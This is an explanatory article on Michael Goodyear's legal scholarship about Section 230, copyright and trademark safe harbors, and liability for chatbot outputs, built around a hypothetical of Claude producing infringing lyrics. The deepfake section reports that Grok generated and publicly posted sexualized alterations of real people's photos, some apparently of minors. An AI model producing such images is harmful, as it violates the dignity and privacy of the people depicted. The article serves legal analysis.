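# Michael Goodyear on Section 230, safe harbors and liability for generative AI

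## How US law treats platforms, and why generative AI is a hard case

In the United States, a company that runs a website is usually not liable for what its users post, even when a post is false and ruins someone's reputation. This protection comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Copyright and trademark law give online services narrower protections. These rules took shape when the typical service stored and displayed other people's words, pictures and sales listings. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce the words and pictures themselves at a user's request, and lawyers disagree about whether the companies that offer them should get similar protection.

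Suppose a user of a review site falsely accuses a local accountant of stealing from clients. The accountant can sue the user for defamation, but a suit against the site will almost certainly fail. Now suppose a chatbot generates the same accusation when someone asks about the accountant. No user wrote it, so if the chatbot's provider has the same immunity as the review site, the accountant may have nobody to sue. Without that immunity, the provider faces a claim over a statement that none of its employees wrote or read.

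Michael P. Goodyear, an associate professor at New York Law School, studies how copyright, trademark and related rights change with technology. According to his Lawfare biography, he previously practiced at the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges, where he represented social media and e-commerce platforms on their liability for what users post.

### Section 230

Two New York decisions created the problem that Congress set out to solve. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal court held that CompuServe was not liable for defamatory material in its online library, because the company did not review the material and had no reason to know what was in it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state trial court reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, much like a newspaper, because it deleted some posts from its message boards for offensiveness and bad taste. Prodigy was therefore responsible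 for the defamatory posts it had failed to delete, although it received over 60,000 messages a day and argued that it could not read them all. After the two decisions, a service was safest if it ignored its users' posts, since removing some bad ones exposed it to liability for the rest.

Congress passed Section 230 the following year, and the conference committee named *Stratton Oakmont* in its report as a decision the section would overrule. Goodyear writes in a study of trademark policies for New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law* that the drafters, Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, thought it implausible that a website could monitor everything its users posted. They also wanted services to moderate more, and *Stratton Oakmont* had punished a company for moderating.

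Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Its main provision, subsection (c)(1), prevents a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" from being treated as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content ..." Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable.

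A defendant who wants the immunity under (c)(1) must satisfy each part of that sentence. It must provide or use an interactive computer service, which Congress defined broadly enough to include providers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content." The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, as a defamation claim does. And the information must come from *another* information content provider. Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" available online. More than one party can meet that definition for a single piece of content, and a company that meets it has no immunity for that content. A chatbot's provider can probably show that it runs an interactive computer service, but it has difficulty showing that the chatbot's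 output came from another information content provider.

Courts soon had to decide whether a service kept its immunity after learning about a specific unlawful post. *Zeran v. America Online* (1997) arose from anonymous messages on an AOL bulletin board advertising T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The messages told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number. Zeran received many angry calls, including death threats, and sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that AOL was immune even if it had notice. The judges thought that because services carried so many messages, liability upon notice would push them to restrict speech and avoid policing their own boards. So the accountant can write to the review site, prove that the post is false, and still have no claim against the site for leaving it up.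 Courts have since applied the immunity to claims of fraud, negligence and invasion of privacy, among others, often dismissing them early.

The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008) is the leading case on how much a company must do to become a co-developer of what its users post. The website matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for one. Subscribers had to disclose their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children into the household, and then state their preferences about roommates on the same points, largely through drop-down menus. Two fair housing groups sued under federal and California discrimination law. The company replied that subscribers supplied the answers and took the last step before their profiles went online.

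The court rejected that defense. The company had written the questions, limited the possible answers and made answering a condition of using the site, so it had helped to develop the profiles. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski answered the argument about the last step by observing that a projectionist who presses the last button before a film appears is not its sole producer. Nearly every website arranges or adds to its users' material, so a broad exception would have left little of the immunity. Kozinski therefore defined "development" as materially contributing to the alleged *unlawfulness* of the content. An ordinary search engine keeps its immunity under this test because it does not filter by unlawful criteria. The Roommates.com system did, sending a gay man no alerts about rooms whose owners had excluded gay men. The court left open whether any of this broke housing law. The law firm Davis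 Wright Tremaine (2008), which had filed a brief for news organizations in support of the website, warned site owners that they might forfeit immunity by going beyond "neutral" tools.

Under the material contribution test, the chatbot's provider seems to have a weak claim to immunity. In the accountant's case, the user supplied only a question, and the provider's system produced the accusation of theft, which makes the sentence defamatory. That is a larger contribution than a drop-down menu. The provider could reply that the system draws on text other people wrote, or that the user's prompt elicited the sentence. The second reply is fairly strong if the user typed in the accusation and asked only for better grammar, but weak if the user asked an innocent question. Scholars are divided on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output, and some members of Congress want to exclude it by statute.

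Section 230 does not protect defendants against copyright or federal trademark claims. Under subsection (e)(2), one of its five exceptions, it neither limits nor expands intellectual property law. Courts disagree about whether that exception extends to state-law rights such as the right of publicity, which lets people control the use of their name, image and likeness.

### Copyright and the DMCA safe harbor

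The protection online services have from copyright liability grew out of a distinction between direct and secondary liability. Direct liability falls on whoever commits the wrong, and secondary liability falls on someone else closely enough connected to it. How close the connection must be varies between areas of law.

In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a former Scientology minister had posted copyrighted Scientology texts on an online bulletin board that got its internet service from Netcom. The copyright owners sued Netcom as a direct infringer. Judge Ronald Whyte rejected this theory because it could make countless parties liable merely for setting up and running systems that the internet needs. He reasoned that because the minister had posted the texts, Netcom could only be secondarily liable for the minister's infringement, if it was liable at all.

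Congress addressed that remaining exposure in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which added section 512 to the Copyright Act. The section contains four safe harbors for different kinds of service. Litigants cite section 512(c) far more than the others. It covers hosts, meaning services that store material "at the direction of a user." Under the U.S. Code, a host gets this protection from damages only if it:

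- adopts, publicizes to its users and reasonably implements a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances;
- accommodates standard technical measures, which copyright owners use to identify or protect their works;
- designates an agent to receive complaints, and gives the agent's details to the public and the Copyright Office;
- does not know of the infringing material, or of facts that make infringement apparent ("red flag" knowledge), or else removes the material expeditiously once it does know;
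- removes material expeditiously after receiving a proper notice from the copyright owner;
- receives no financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.

The result is a notice-and-takedown system in which the host has no duty to look for infringement. The sender of a notice must identify the copyrighted work and say where the infringing copy is. They must also give contact details, sign the notice, state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized and affirm under penalty of perjury that they may act for the owner. The user who posted the material can respond with a counter-notice. A host that wants protection against the user's claims must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless it hears that the complainant has gone to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice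 is liable for the damage it causes.

Section 230 has no comparable list of conditions. AOL kept its immunity in *Zeran* whether or not it had notice, while a video site that ignores a valid copyright notice loses the safe harbor for that video. The site is still not automatically liable, because the copyright owner has to prove direct or secondary infringement.

Chatbots are hard to fit into this scheme. A host stores a file that a user chose to upload, and a copyright holder can identify that file in a notice. When a chatbot generates an infringing song lyric, the user has asked for a song but has not supplied the copied words. Deleting the saved conversation also does little good, since the same system may generate the lyric again for the next person who asks.

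The Supreme Court also changed how much the safe harbor matters in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sued Cox, an internet access provider, after sending it 163,148 notices of infringement over about two years, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. Their surviving theory was contributory liability, a form of secondary liability for helping or encouraging someone else's infringement. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider's knowledge of infringement is not enough. The provider must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one without substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, observes that the majority seemingly rejected the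 older test of knowledge plus material contribution.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected that the new rule makes the safe harbor obsolete, because an access provider that faces no realistic risk of liability has no reason to meet conditions for avoiding it. Thomas answered that the DMCA only created defenses and never imposed liability on companies that serve known infringers. Sotomayor seems right about the incentives, at least for access providers. But the decision did not address direct liability or vicarious liability, which applies to a party that profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. For generative AI, the ruling makes it more important to determine who the direct infringer is. A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a songwriter who cannot show inducement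 would now do better to argue that the provider itself made the copy.

### Trademark and *Tiffany v. eBay*

Congress never passed an equivalent of section 512 for trademarks, so judges worked out a rule case by case. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jewelry company sued eBay over sellers' listings of alleged knockoffs. The Second Circuit held that an online service is contributorily liable only if it knows of specific infringing listings and fails to remove them. Knowing generally that the site has counterfeits is not enough. eBay had removed the listings it learned about, and it won.

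Goodyear calls this rule common-law notice-and-takedown. It shares the DMCA's core idea but almost none of its detail. Courts have not prescribed the contents of a notice, a counter-notice procedure or a policy on repeat infringers. Goodyear examined the policies of 45 platforms to see how companies fill those gaps. Before the *Cox* decision, he pointed out that the trademark standard could change, perhaps by borrowing from copyright, and that platforms would have no statutory safe harbor to protect them if it did.

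### Goodyear's writing on the three areas

Goodyear's main text on generative AI, the essay *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), is about copyright. His law review article *Infringing Information Architectures* (2025) explains some of the background, the role of intent in copyright's secondary liability rules. *Dignity and Deepfakes* (2026) concerns the right of publicity and the platforms that host realistic fake images of people, so Section 230 is also relevant. The trademark study deals mainly with *Tiffany v. eBay* and uses Section 230 and the DMCA for comparison.

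Goodyear's work on AI providers is mainly about copyright, and his work on Section 230 is mainly about hosts of user posts. Readers must therefore largely infer what he would say about a defamatory sentence generated by a chatbot, as in the accountant's complaint.

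## An infringing song lyric: Goodyear's proposal for copyright

Goodyear builds his argument on a hypothetical in which a college student named Shane wants to write a song for his boyfriend. Shane asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the lyrics to a generic love song. He sets them to music, sings the song to his boyfriend and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. The lyrics are similar to those of Taylor Swift's 2008 hit "Love Story," but Shane does not realize this and never mentioned Swift in his request.

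Ignorance does not excuse copyright infringement, although it can lower the damages. Goodyear mentions a maximum of $150,000, which the Copyright Act reserves for willful infringers, and estimates that Shane could owe tens of thousands of dollars. Claude copied the lyrics when it generated them, and Shane copied them again when he sang them and put the recording online. Goodyear focuses mainly on who should be liable for the generated lyrics. Shane is probably liable for the recording regardless of who is responsible for Claude's output, because he chose to publish it.

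### Does the DMCA safe harbor cover generated text?

Anthropic could not use Section 230 against a claim by Swift, because the statute does not affect copyright law. The company would have to invoke section 512(c), the safe harbor for material that a service stores at a user's direction. YouTube fits that description well, since Shane chose and uploaded the file.

Anthropic might make the same argument about Shane's saved conversation, which sits on its servers because he asked for the lyrics. That could protect it from a claim over the saved copy. But section 512(c) covers infringement that occurs by reason of storage, and Swift's main complaint would be that Claude produced the lyrics, which happened before there was anything to store. The safe harbor seems a poor fit, even if Anthropic met all its conditions.

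Lin and Guan (2025), in *From safe harbours to AI harbours*, trace the mismatch to the DMCA's assumption that intermediaries are passive. They propose adding a section to the statute that would give AI companies immunity if they met duties that depend on their role. Suppliers of training data would disclose where it came from. Developers would curate their datasets, watermark outputs and reduce memorization, a model's tendency to reproduce passages from its training data. Companies that deploy a model would filter its outputs, handle complaints and adopt policies on repeat infringers. An "AI Division" in the Copyright Office would certify and audit all three groups. Anthropic both develops and deploys Claude, so it would have both sets of duties. Congress would have to enact this scheme, whereas Goodyear wants courts to work from doctrines they already have.

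### Three stages of infringement

Goodyear divides the history of infringement into three stages. At first the infringer was whoever painted the picture or copied the music by hand. As machines became more complex, several parties contributed to each copy, and courts had to decide which of them was the infringer. Goodyear calls this mechanical infringement. One of his examples is a remote video recorder, where a company runs the equipment and a customer selects the programs. The third stage is infringement through a generative AI system, which he calls *artificial infringement*. He thinks courts can apply the volition requirement they developed for machines to it.

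Under the volition requirement, a direct infringer must be the one who caused the copying. The requirement goes back to *Netcom*, the 1995 case about Scientology texts on a bulletin board. Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026) describes how appeals courts extended it. In 2004, the Fourth Circuit protected a real estate listings site that screened its users' photographs. In *Cartoon Network* (2008), the Second Circuit held that a cable company was not directly liable for copies made on its remote recorder, because the customer had pressed the button. The Supreme Court has never clearly endorsed the requirement. It could have done so in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), but only Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent discussed volition.

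A court that applied the button test literally would find Shane to be the infringer because he typed the prompt. Goodyear reads volition more broadly, as a question of who willed or caused the infringement, and he thinks neither the user nor the developer usually did. Shane selected only a type of song, whereas a cable customer selects a particular program to record. Anthropic did not choose the words either, and it probably took measures to prevent infringing outputs, as most providers do. Some systems, for example, refuse to imitate Picasso or Dalí. Neither Shane nor Anthropic could have predicted exactly what Claude would write.

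Goodyear makes exceptions for some users and developers. Users probably do cause an infringement if they set out to get one or trick the system into bypassing its safeguards. Developers probably do too if their system is almost guaranteed to infringe most of the time, whether through malice or poor design.

Two academics disputed this analysis in *AI and Copyright Law*, a 2025 forum in *Issues in Science and Technology*. One, who teaches management and analytics at New York University, would leave responsibility with the user. On this view, Claude is a tool like a photocopier, and Shane could have run the lyrics through plagiarism-detection software before he shared them. Developers could add automatic warnings, but the user's duty would come first. This view is reasonable for the YouTube recording but less so for the lyrics themselves, because Shane cannot check them until Claude has generated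 them. The comparison with a photocopier is also weak, since a person who photocopies a songbook can see what they are copying.

Copyhype, a copyright blog, criticizes the volition test for a different reason. It argues that courts looking for whoever took the last step assume each copy has a single cause, and so overlook the company that designed, ran and profited from the system. Copyhype would instead use proximate causation, the general tort test of whether a harm is closely enough connected to someone's conduct. Shane's prompt and Anthropic's design could then both be causes. Goodyear's reasoning leaves a gap here, because Shane and Anthropic may each have helped to cause the exact words without controlling them. Goranin, in *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, also treats volition as a kind of proximate causation, and explores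 how a developer's precautions might affect the result. If precautions count in a developer's favor, taking them could defeat a direct infringement claim that the developer would otherwise lose.

### Four reasons against automatic liability

Courts could avoid the inquiry by making either the provider or the user liable for every infringing output. Goodyear gives four reasons against this, some stronger than others.

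Goodyear begins with the precedent that providers are generally not liable merely for offering a product that has substantial lawful uses. The Supreme Court applied that principle to the Betamax video recorder in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), because people could lawfully record a program to watch later. The case is less useful to a company whose own system generated the infringing text, because the studios wanted to hold Sony responsible for copies that its customers made.

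Goodyear also relies on the Copyright Office, which refuses to register AI-generated works because neither the developer nor the user sufficiently controls the expression. He reasons that they lack control over the infringement for the same reason. Yet people can infringe without controlling any expression, for example by photocopying a novel someone else wrote.

His remaining reasons are practical. Automatic liability could deter new companies and entrench wealthy ones such as OpenAI and Meta, and it might not prevent much infringement, because developers cannot precisely control their models. The worry about competition is plausible. The doubt about preventing infringement seems overstated, since Goodyear says that developers can filter prompts and outputs and reduce how often a model reproduces its training data. A company that had to pay for each infringing lyric would presumably do more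 of this.

The other contributor to the forum, a law professor at the University of Texas, offers a better argument against automatic liability. Measures that block infringing outputs also block some lawful ones. A developer earns only a small part of what the lawful outputs are worth to society, so if it had to pay for every infringement, it would block too many of them. This argument holds even if developers respond strongly to the threat of liability.

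### The AI system as a legal person

Goodyear concludes that the direct infringer should be the AI system itself, because it determines the words. The law could treat the system as a fictitious person, as it does corporations and, he adds, pet animals. Claude has no money to pay Swift, but naming it as the direct infringer would make secondary liability possible. A company can be secondarily liable only for *someone else's* infringement, so if neither Shane nor Anthropic directly infringed when Claude generated the lyrics, there is no infringement for Anthropic to be secondarily liable for. If Claude is the direct infringer, courts can consider whether Anthropic or Shane did anything culpable.

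The Texas professor calls this a "clever conceptual scarecrow." Corporate personality allows people to pool resources, and legal personality for pets gives a voice to interests the law might otherwise ignore. Neither purpose applies to Claude. The professor doubts that lawmakers would create a new kind of person for such a limited goal and thinks an open debate about what standard AI companies should meet would be more productive. That seems right. Goodyear wants courts to grant the legal personality, but he cites no case in which a court has granted it to a machine.

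The fiction could also hurt the companies that Goodyear wants to protect. Vicarious liability depends on profit and supervision, not on knowledge, and Anthropic clearly has some ability to supervise Claude. Goodyear rejects a rule like the one that makes employers answer for their employees, because it would bring back automatic liability. But his proposal treats Claude as a person, so he needs to explain why courts should not treat it as something like an employee. Anthropic would probably argue that it does not profit directly from infringing outputs. The Fourth Circuit accepted a similar argument when it threw out the vicarious claim against Cox, the internet access provider.

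### Notice-and-revision

Goodyear would treat the AI system as the direct infringer and make developers and users secondarily liable if they induced or encouraged it to infringe. A developer could also be liable if it knew about an infringement and "materially contributed" to it. He would apply this second rule through a *notice-and-revision* test. Once Anthropic learned about Shane's lyrics, it would have to act to prevent similar infringements. The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed a comparable duty, which he calls notice-and-blocking, for false and defamatory outputs.

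Revision is harder than takedown because YouTube only has to remove a file, while Anthropic would have to change how Claude responds to other users and decide which future lyrics are too similar to "Love Story." A filter for exact lines would miss close paraphrases, but a broader one might block lawful songs about Romeo and Juliet, whom Swift's song also mentions. Goodyear does not specify how far the duty extends or how a developer could contest a notice it thought was mistaken.

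The test reflects the account of intent in Goodyear's *Infringing Information Architectures* (2025), which draws on the history of secondary liability. The article concerns systems that people use to store and share content, from Netflix to TikTok. For almost fifty years, copyright owners have tried to make the providers of such systems broadly liable for their users' infringements. Goodyear argues that courts and Congress have used intent to limit these claims, often without saying so. He defines intent as action or inaction by someone who is aware of a particular alleged infringement and whose conduct is substantially certain to facilitate or further it. He suggests that this framework could also guide the law on newer systems, including generative AI.

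Under this definition, Anthropic does not intend to infringe merely because it expects that Claude will sometimes produce infringing lyrics. It might have that intent if it ignored Swift's complaint, but Swift would still have to show that further infringement was substantially certain. That is easy to show when a host leaves a file online, but harder with a chatbot, which may answer the same request differently each time.

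The Texas professor argues that a duty to respond to individual notices is too little, because developers shape the risk through their initial design choices. The professor would require reasonable design precautions, a negligence standard that copyright law currently lacks. Swift could then argue that Anthropic should have tested Claude for memorized lyrics before releasing it. Under notice-and-revision, Anthropic would not be liable to her for infringement that occurs before it learns of the problem.

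The partial answer in Goodyear's essay is that a provider cannot evaluate every possible prompt in advance, and that duties that apply only afterward cost new companies less. This is a good argument against liability for every output, but a weaker one against a negligence rule, which would require only reasonable precautions. Lin and Guan's proposal could reduce the remaining uncertainty about what is reasonable, since an agency would endorse technical standards in advance.

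### Notice-and-revision after *Cox*

Goodyear published the essay and the article before the Supreme Court decided *Cox* in March 2026. His test relies on the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution. Ochoa notes that appeals courts had used that standard for over 50 years. Under the majority's rule in *Cox*, knowing about infringement does not make a provider contributorily liable, even if it does too little in response. A developer who receives a notice and fails to revise its system is in much the same position.

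Goodyear's inducement rule survives because the majority reaffirmed *Grokster* (2005). The defendants in that case had promoted their file-sharing software as a tool for infringement, and an AI company that advertised its chatbot that way would still be liable. According to AEI's *Sony loss strengthens Sony standard in Cox ISP copyright decision*, developers are unlikely to face contributory liability for infringing content that users generate independently, unless there is evidence of such marketing or design.

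Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion is much closer to Goodyear's position. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, and she explained that the common law sometimes infers intent when a person knows that a result is substantially certain and goes ahead anyway. Goodyear's definition also uses the phrase "substantially certain". But Sotomayor's view was in the minority, and even she thought that Cox lacked the necessary intent.

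Swift might try to distinguish Anthropic from Cox because Anthropic runs Claude and can change it, whereas Justice Thomas observed that internet access providers cannot identify individual users or directly control what they do. But his rule contains no exception for providers with more control. A continuing relationship with users may not be enough either, since Cox had one with its subscribers and still won, though Anderson argues in New York University's *Journal of Intellectual Property and Entertainment Law* that such a relationship could deprive AI developers of the protection of the Betamax decision.

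Early rulings leave a little more room for liability. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* (2026) discusses a photographer who says he sent Twitter over 100 takedown notices and got no response. Six days after *Cox*, a federal court in California let his claims proceed, reasoning that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. If other courts agree, developers who ignore every notice may still be liable. But the court had to assume that the photographer's allegations were true, and its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the majority's rule about knowledge in *Cox*.

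In another case, authors sued NVIDIA over scripts that allegedly helped its customers download a dataset containing pirated books. The court considered the scripts separately from the larger AI toolkit and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. That approach would not help Swift much, because Claude's ability to write lyrics has many lawful uses.

A duty to revise after notice therefore probably does not survive as a form of contributory liability, although Congress could create one by statute. This is a serious problem for Goodyear's scheme. He would relieve Anthropic of direct liability in most cases because he expects it to be secondarily liable if it ignores a notice. After *Cox*, Swift might have only a worthless claim against Claude and a claim against Shane over his recording. Copyhype quotes Scalia in *Aereo*, who explained that the volition requirement is meant to channel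 claims into the right category, not to excuse defendants altogether. Copyhype argues that courts should reconsider how narrowly they define direct liability now that secondary liability has narrowed.

### Lawsuits over outputs

Courts have begun to receive direct claims of this kind. In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court in China held an AI provider liable for an output that infringed the copyright in Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Goodyear describes the ruling, which does not bind American courts, as the first on generative AI and copyright infringement.

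The closest American parallel to Shane's case is *Concord v. Anthropic*, in which music publishers are suing over Claude's use of song lyrics. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers asked the court in March to find that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs. Anthropic responded in April that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). It added that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs at issue, and that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics. Its argument would make Shane the infringer, a result Goodyear rejects. Anthropic also says that the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night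 before it filed, less than a month after *Cox*. The claim over outputs now depends largely on direct infringement.

Judge Eumi Lee may not need to decide who caused every output. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing on October 21, she suggested AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. If Shane's lyrics were fair use, nobody would have infringed by generating them. Nine days later, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs in the case. The categories also matter for causation, because someone who asks for the exact words of a famous song does much more to cause the copying than Shane did.

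## A deepfake on a social network: Goodyear on Section 230 and the duty to remove

On January 2, 2026, a South Carolina woman posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on Elon Musk's social network X. By the next day Grok, the chatbot built into X, had altered the photograph to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly. *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the class action that followed against xAI, the Musk company that operates Grok.

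Goodyear starts from the same controversy in his Lawfare essay *Kodak to Deepfakes* (2026). He attributes its scale to the combination of an image generator with few safeguards and one of the world's most popular social networks. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict children. Goodyear uses "deepfake" more broadly, for any realistic synthetic image, video or recording of a real person. His examples include an educator in Baltimore who received death threats over fake audio of racist slurs.

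### Provider and host

In the lyrics case, Anthropic provided the chatbot and YouTube hosted the song. Here, xAI provides Grok and X hosts what people post, and the two companies are under common ownership. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake Abuse* (2026) explains that users could tag Grok in a post, ask it to edit an image and get the result as a public reply.

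If a user generates an image with Grok and then uploads it to X, X is an ordinary host, and Section 230 protects it against most state-law claims. If Grok posts the image itself, X could still argue that the image came from *another* content provider, either xAI or the user who tagged Grok. A plaintiff would answer that X helped to develop the image by building Grok into its service. Some images have no host. One plaintiff in the class action alleges that her father used Grok to sexualize pictures of her as a minor. Nobody shared those pictures on X, so her claim depends on xAI's role as provider.

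xAI's best argument for immunity is that the user decides to undress someone. An instruction such as "Remove her clothes" contributes much more to the wrong than an innocent question about an accountant. But the user supplies only a clothed photograph and a few words, and Grok produces the realistic body that makes the result abusive. Under the material contribution test from *Roommates.com*, that looks like developing the unlawful part of the content.

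The argument is also hard to reconcile with free speech claims. In a separate lawsuit over a Minnesota law, xAI described Grok's output as "images and videos that users create," according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). The state replied that a company that only facilitates its users' content has no speech of its own to protect. It cited *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held a website immune under Section 230. If xAI calls the images its own speech, it strengthens its First Amendment claim but weakens any claim to immunity. But Minnesota's description of Grok as a mere tool could help xAI against victims who sue for damages.

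No court appears to have ruled on Section 230 in a Grok case, and it is unclear whether xAI or X has pleaded it in one. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, suggested that a suit by three Tennessee teenagers might test the statute. The reported disputes in the class action have been procedural. xAI asked the judge to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, and it opposed the plaintiffs' use of pseudonyms. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the judge declined to pause or transfer the case.

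Some plaintiffs may avoid Section 230 by suing over the product itself. Baltimore's complaint, announced in DiCello Levitt's *City of Baltimore Sues Over Grok AI's Role* (2026), accuses X and xAI of breaking a consumer protection ordinance by designing, marketing and deploying Grok. A court could see that as a claim about the companies' own conduct, which Section 230 does not cover.

In a different kind of case, filed in 2025, X argued that Section 230 overrode a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. The judge threw out that claim, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

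*Bouck v. Meta*, a dispute over Facebook ads, comes closest to a ruling on the provider's role. In March 2026, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because its generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. The defense succeeded that same month in *Suddeth* because the plaintiffs focused on how algorithms amplified content. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost because federal securities law preempted their claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. If other courts make the same distinction, xAI will struggle to claim immunity for images Grok generates, while X will keep it for images that users upload.

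### Dissemination and creation

Goodyear wants the law to concentrate on the platforms where deepfakes spread. In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, he describes three harms to victims: they lose control over how they present themselves, their reputation suffers, and they may feel enough shame to withdraw from other people. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared people in everyday life to actors keeping up a front before an audience. Making a deepfake already takes some control away from the person it depicts, but Goodyear thinks its spread online causes most of the harm.

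Goodyear's historical model is the reaction to Kodak's portable camera. Strangers could take someone's picture, and mass-circulation newspapers could then publish it. In 1890, Samuel Warren and the future Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis responded to this threat in a law review article, "The Right to Privacy." The right they proposed later developed into the right of publicity.

Minnesota has taken the opposite approach. A law enacted in May 2026 forbids companies from offering tools that "nudify" identifiable people, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. In September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it. His order, quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026), describes the ban as a response to the state's conclusion that acting against users after images have circulated "is not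 enough." A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law a month later, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The evidence that Minnesota's legislators heard supports both approaches. More than half of victims do not know who made the images, according to testimony cited by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. They cannot sue the creator, so a duty on the host would help them. But a victim must find an image before she can ask anyone to remove it. One woman did not know for over seven months that fake pictures of her were on several pornography sites. Another, whose friend had made images of her and more than 80 other women, still does not know where the images are. Goodyear accepts that limiting circulation would not solve the whole problem, though he expects it to prevent the worst harms.

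### Why a victim cannot easily sue the host

If a user posts a deepfake of a woman on X, she may be able to sue that user for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress or false light, which means publicly portraying her in a misleading and highly offensive way. Section 230 blocks the same claims against X, even after she has reported the image, just as it protected AOL in *Zeran*. Goodyear argues that platforms therefore have an incentive to leave deepfakes up.

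Section 230 doesn't bar copyright and trademark claims, but they rarely fit the harm. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a picture, so the person shown usually doesn't unless it is a selfie, and copyright protects only the picture, not the face in it. Very few people have a trademark in their likeness. Matthew McConaughey has registered a clip of himself saying "Alright, alright, alright," but such registrations usually cover only a specific depiction. Both areas of law also deal mainly with economic loss, which is not the main harm to a student whose classmates pass around a fake nude.

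### The right of publicity as intellectual property

Goodyear proposes using the right of publicity. To win such a claim, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant used her identity for its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. If the right counts as intellectual property, subsection (e)(2) exempts it from Section 230, and X could be liable for a deepfake it knows about and leaves online. Goodyear points out that the right already counts as intellectual property under the prevailing definition. His argument relies on the existing statute, and *Dignity and Deepfakes* states in a footnote that it "does not contemplate amending § 230."

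Two federal appeals courts disagree about whether the exception covers state law. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of adult photographs sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites displaying stolen pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property law, so the state right of publicity claim failed. State laws vary widely, and the judges thought exposing websites to all of them would defeat the purpose of the immunity. In *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), a Philadelphia newscaster sued after a security camera photograph of her appeared in online dating ads. The Third Circuit held that the exception also covers state law and revived her claim against Facebook.

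Because of this disagreement, where a victim sues matters. Federal courts in California must follow *CCBill*, so a right of publicity claim against X as a host would probably fail there. Texas is in neither circuit, and a judge there could follow *Hepp*. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas, which might help them on this one point.

Goodyear needs the right of publicity to count as intellectual property so that Section 230 does not apply, but he also wants to restore the right's original purpose of protecting dignity. These aims are in tension. The Supreme Court's only decision on the right, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), described it in economic terms, and many courts now require a commercial use. This requirement would cover a fake advertisement but few sexual deepfakes. Goodyear would drop it and ask, as some California tests do,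 whether the defendant gained any advantage, which could include satisfying a wish for revenge.

But the more the right protects dignity, the more it resembles the privacy claims that Section 230 blocks. *Hepp* does not resolve this problem, because the Pennsylvania statute in that case protects people whose name or likeness has commercial value, and the newscaster's picture had appeared in advertising. A court would have to go considerably further than *Hepp* to protect a middle school student.

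### The TAKE IT DOWN and NO FAKES Acts

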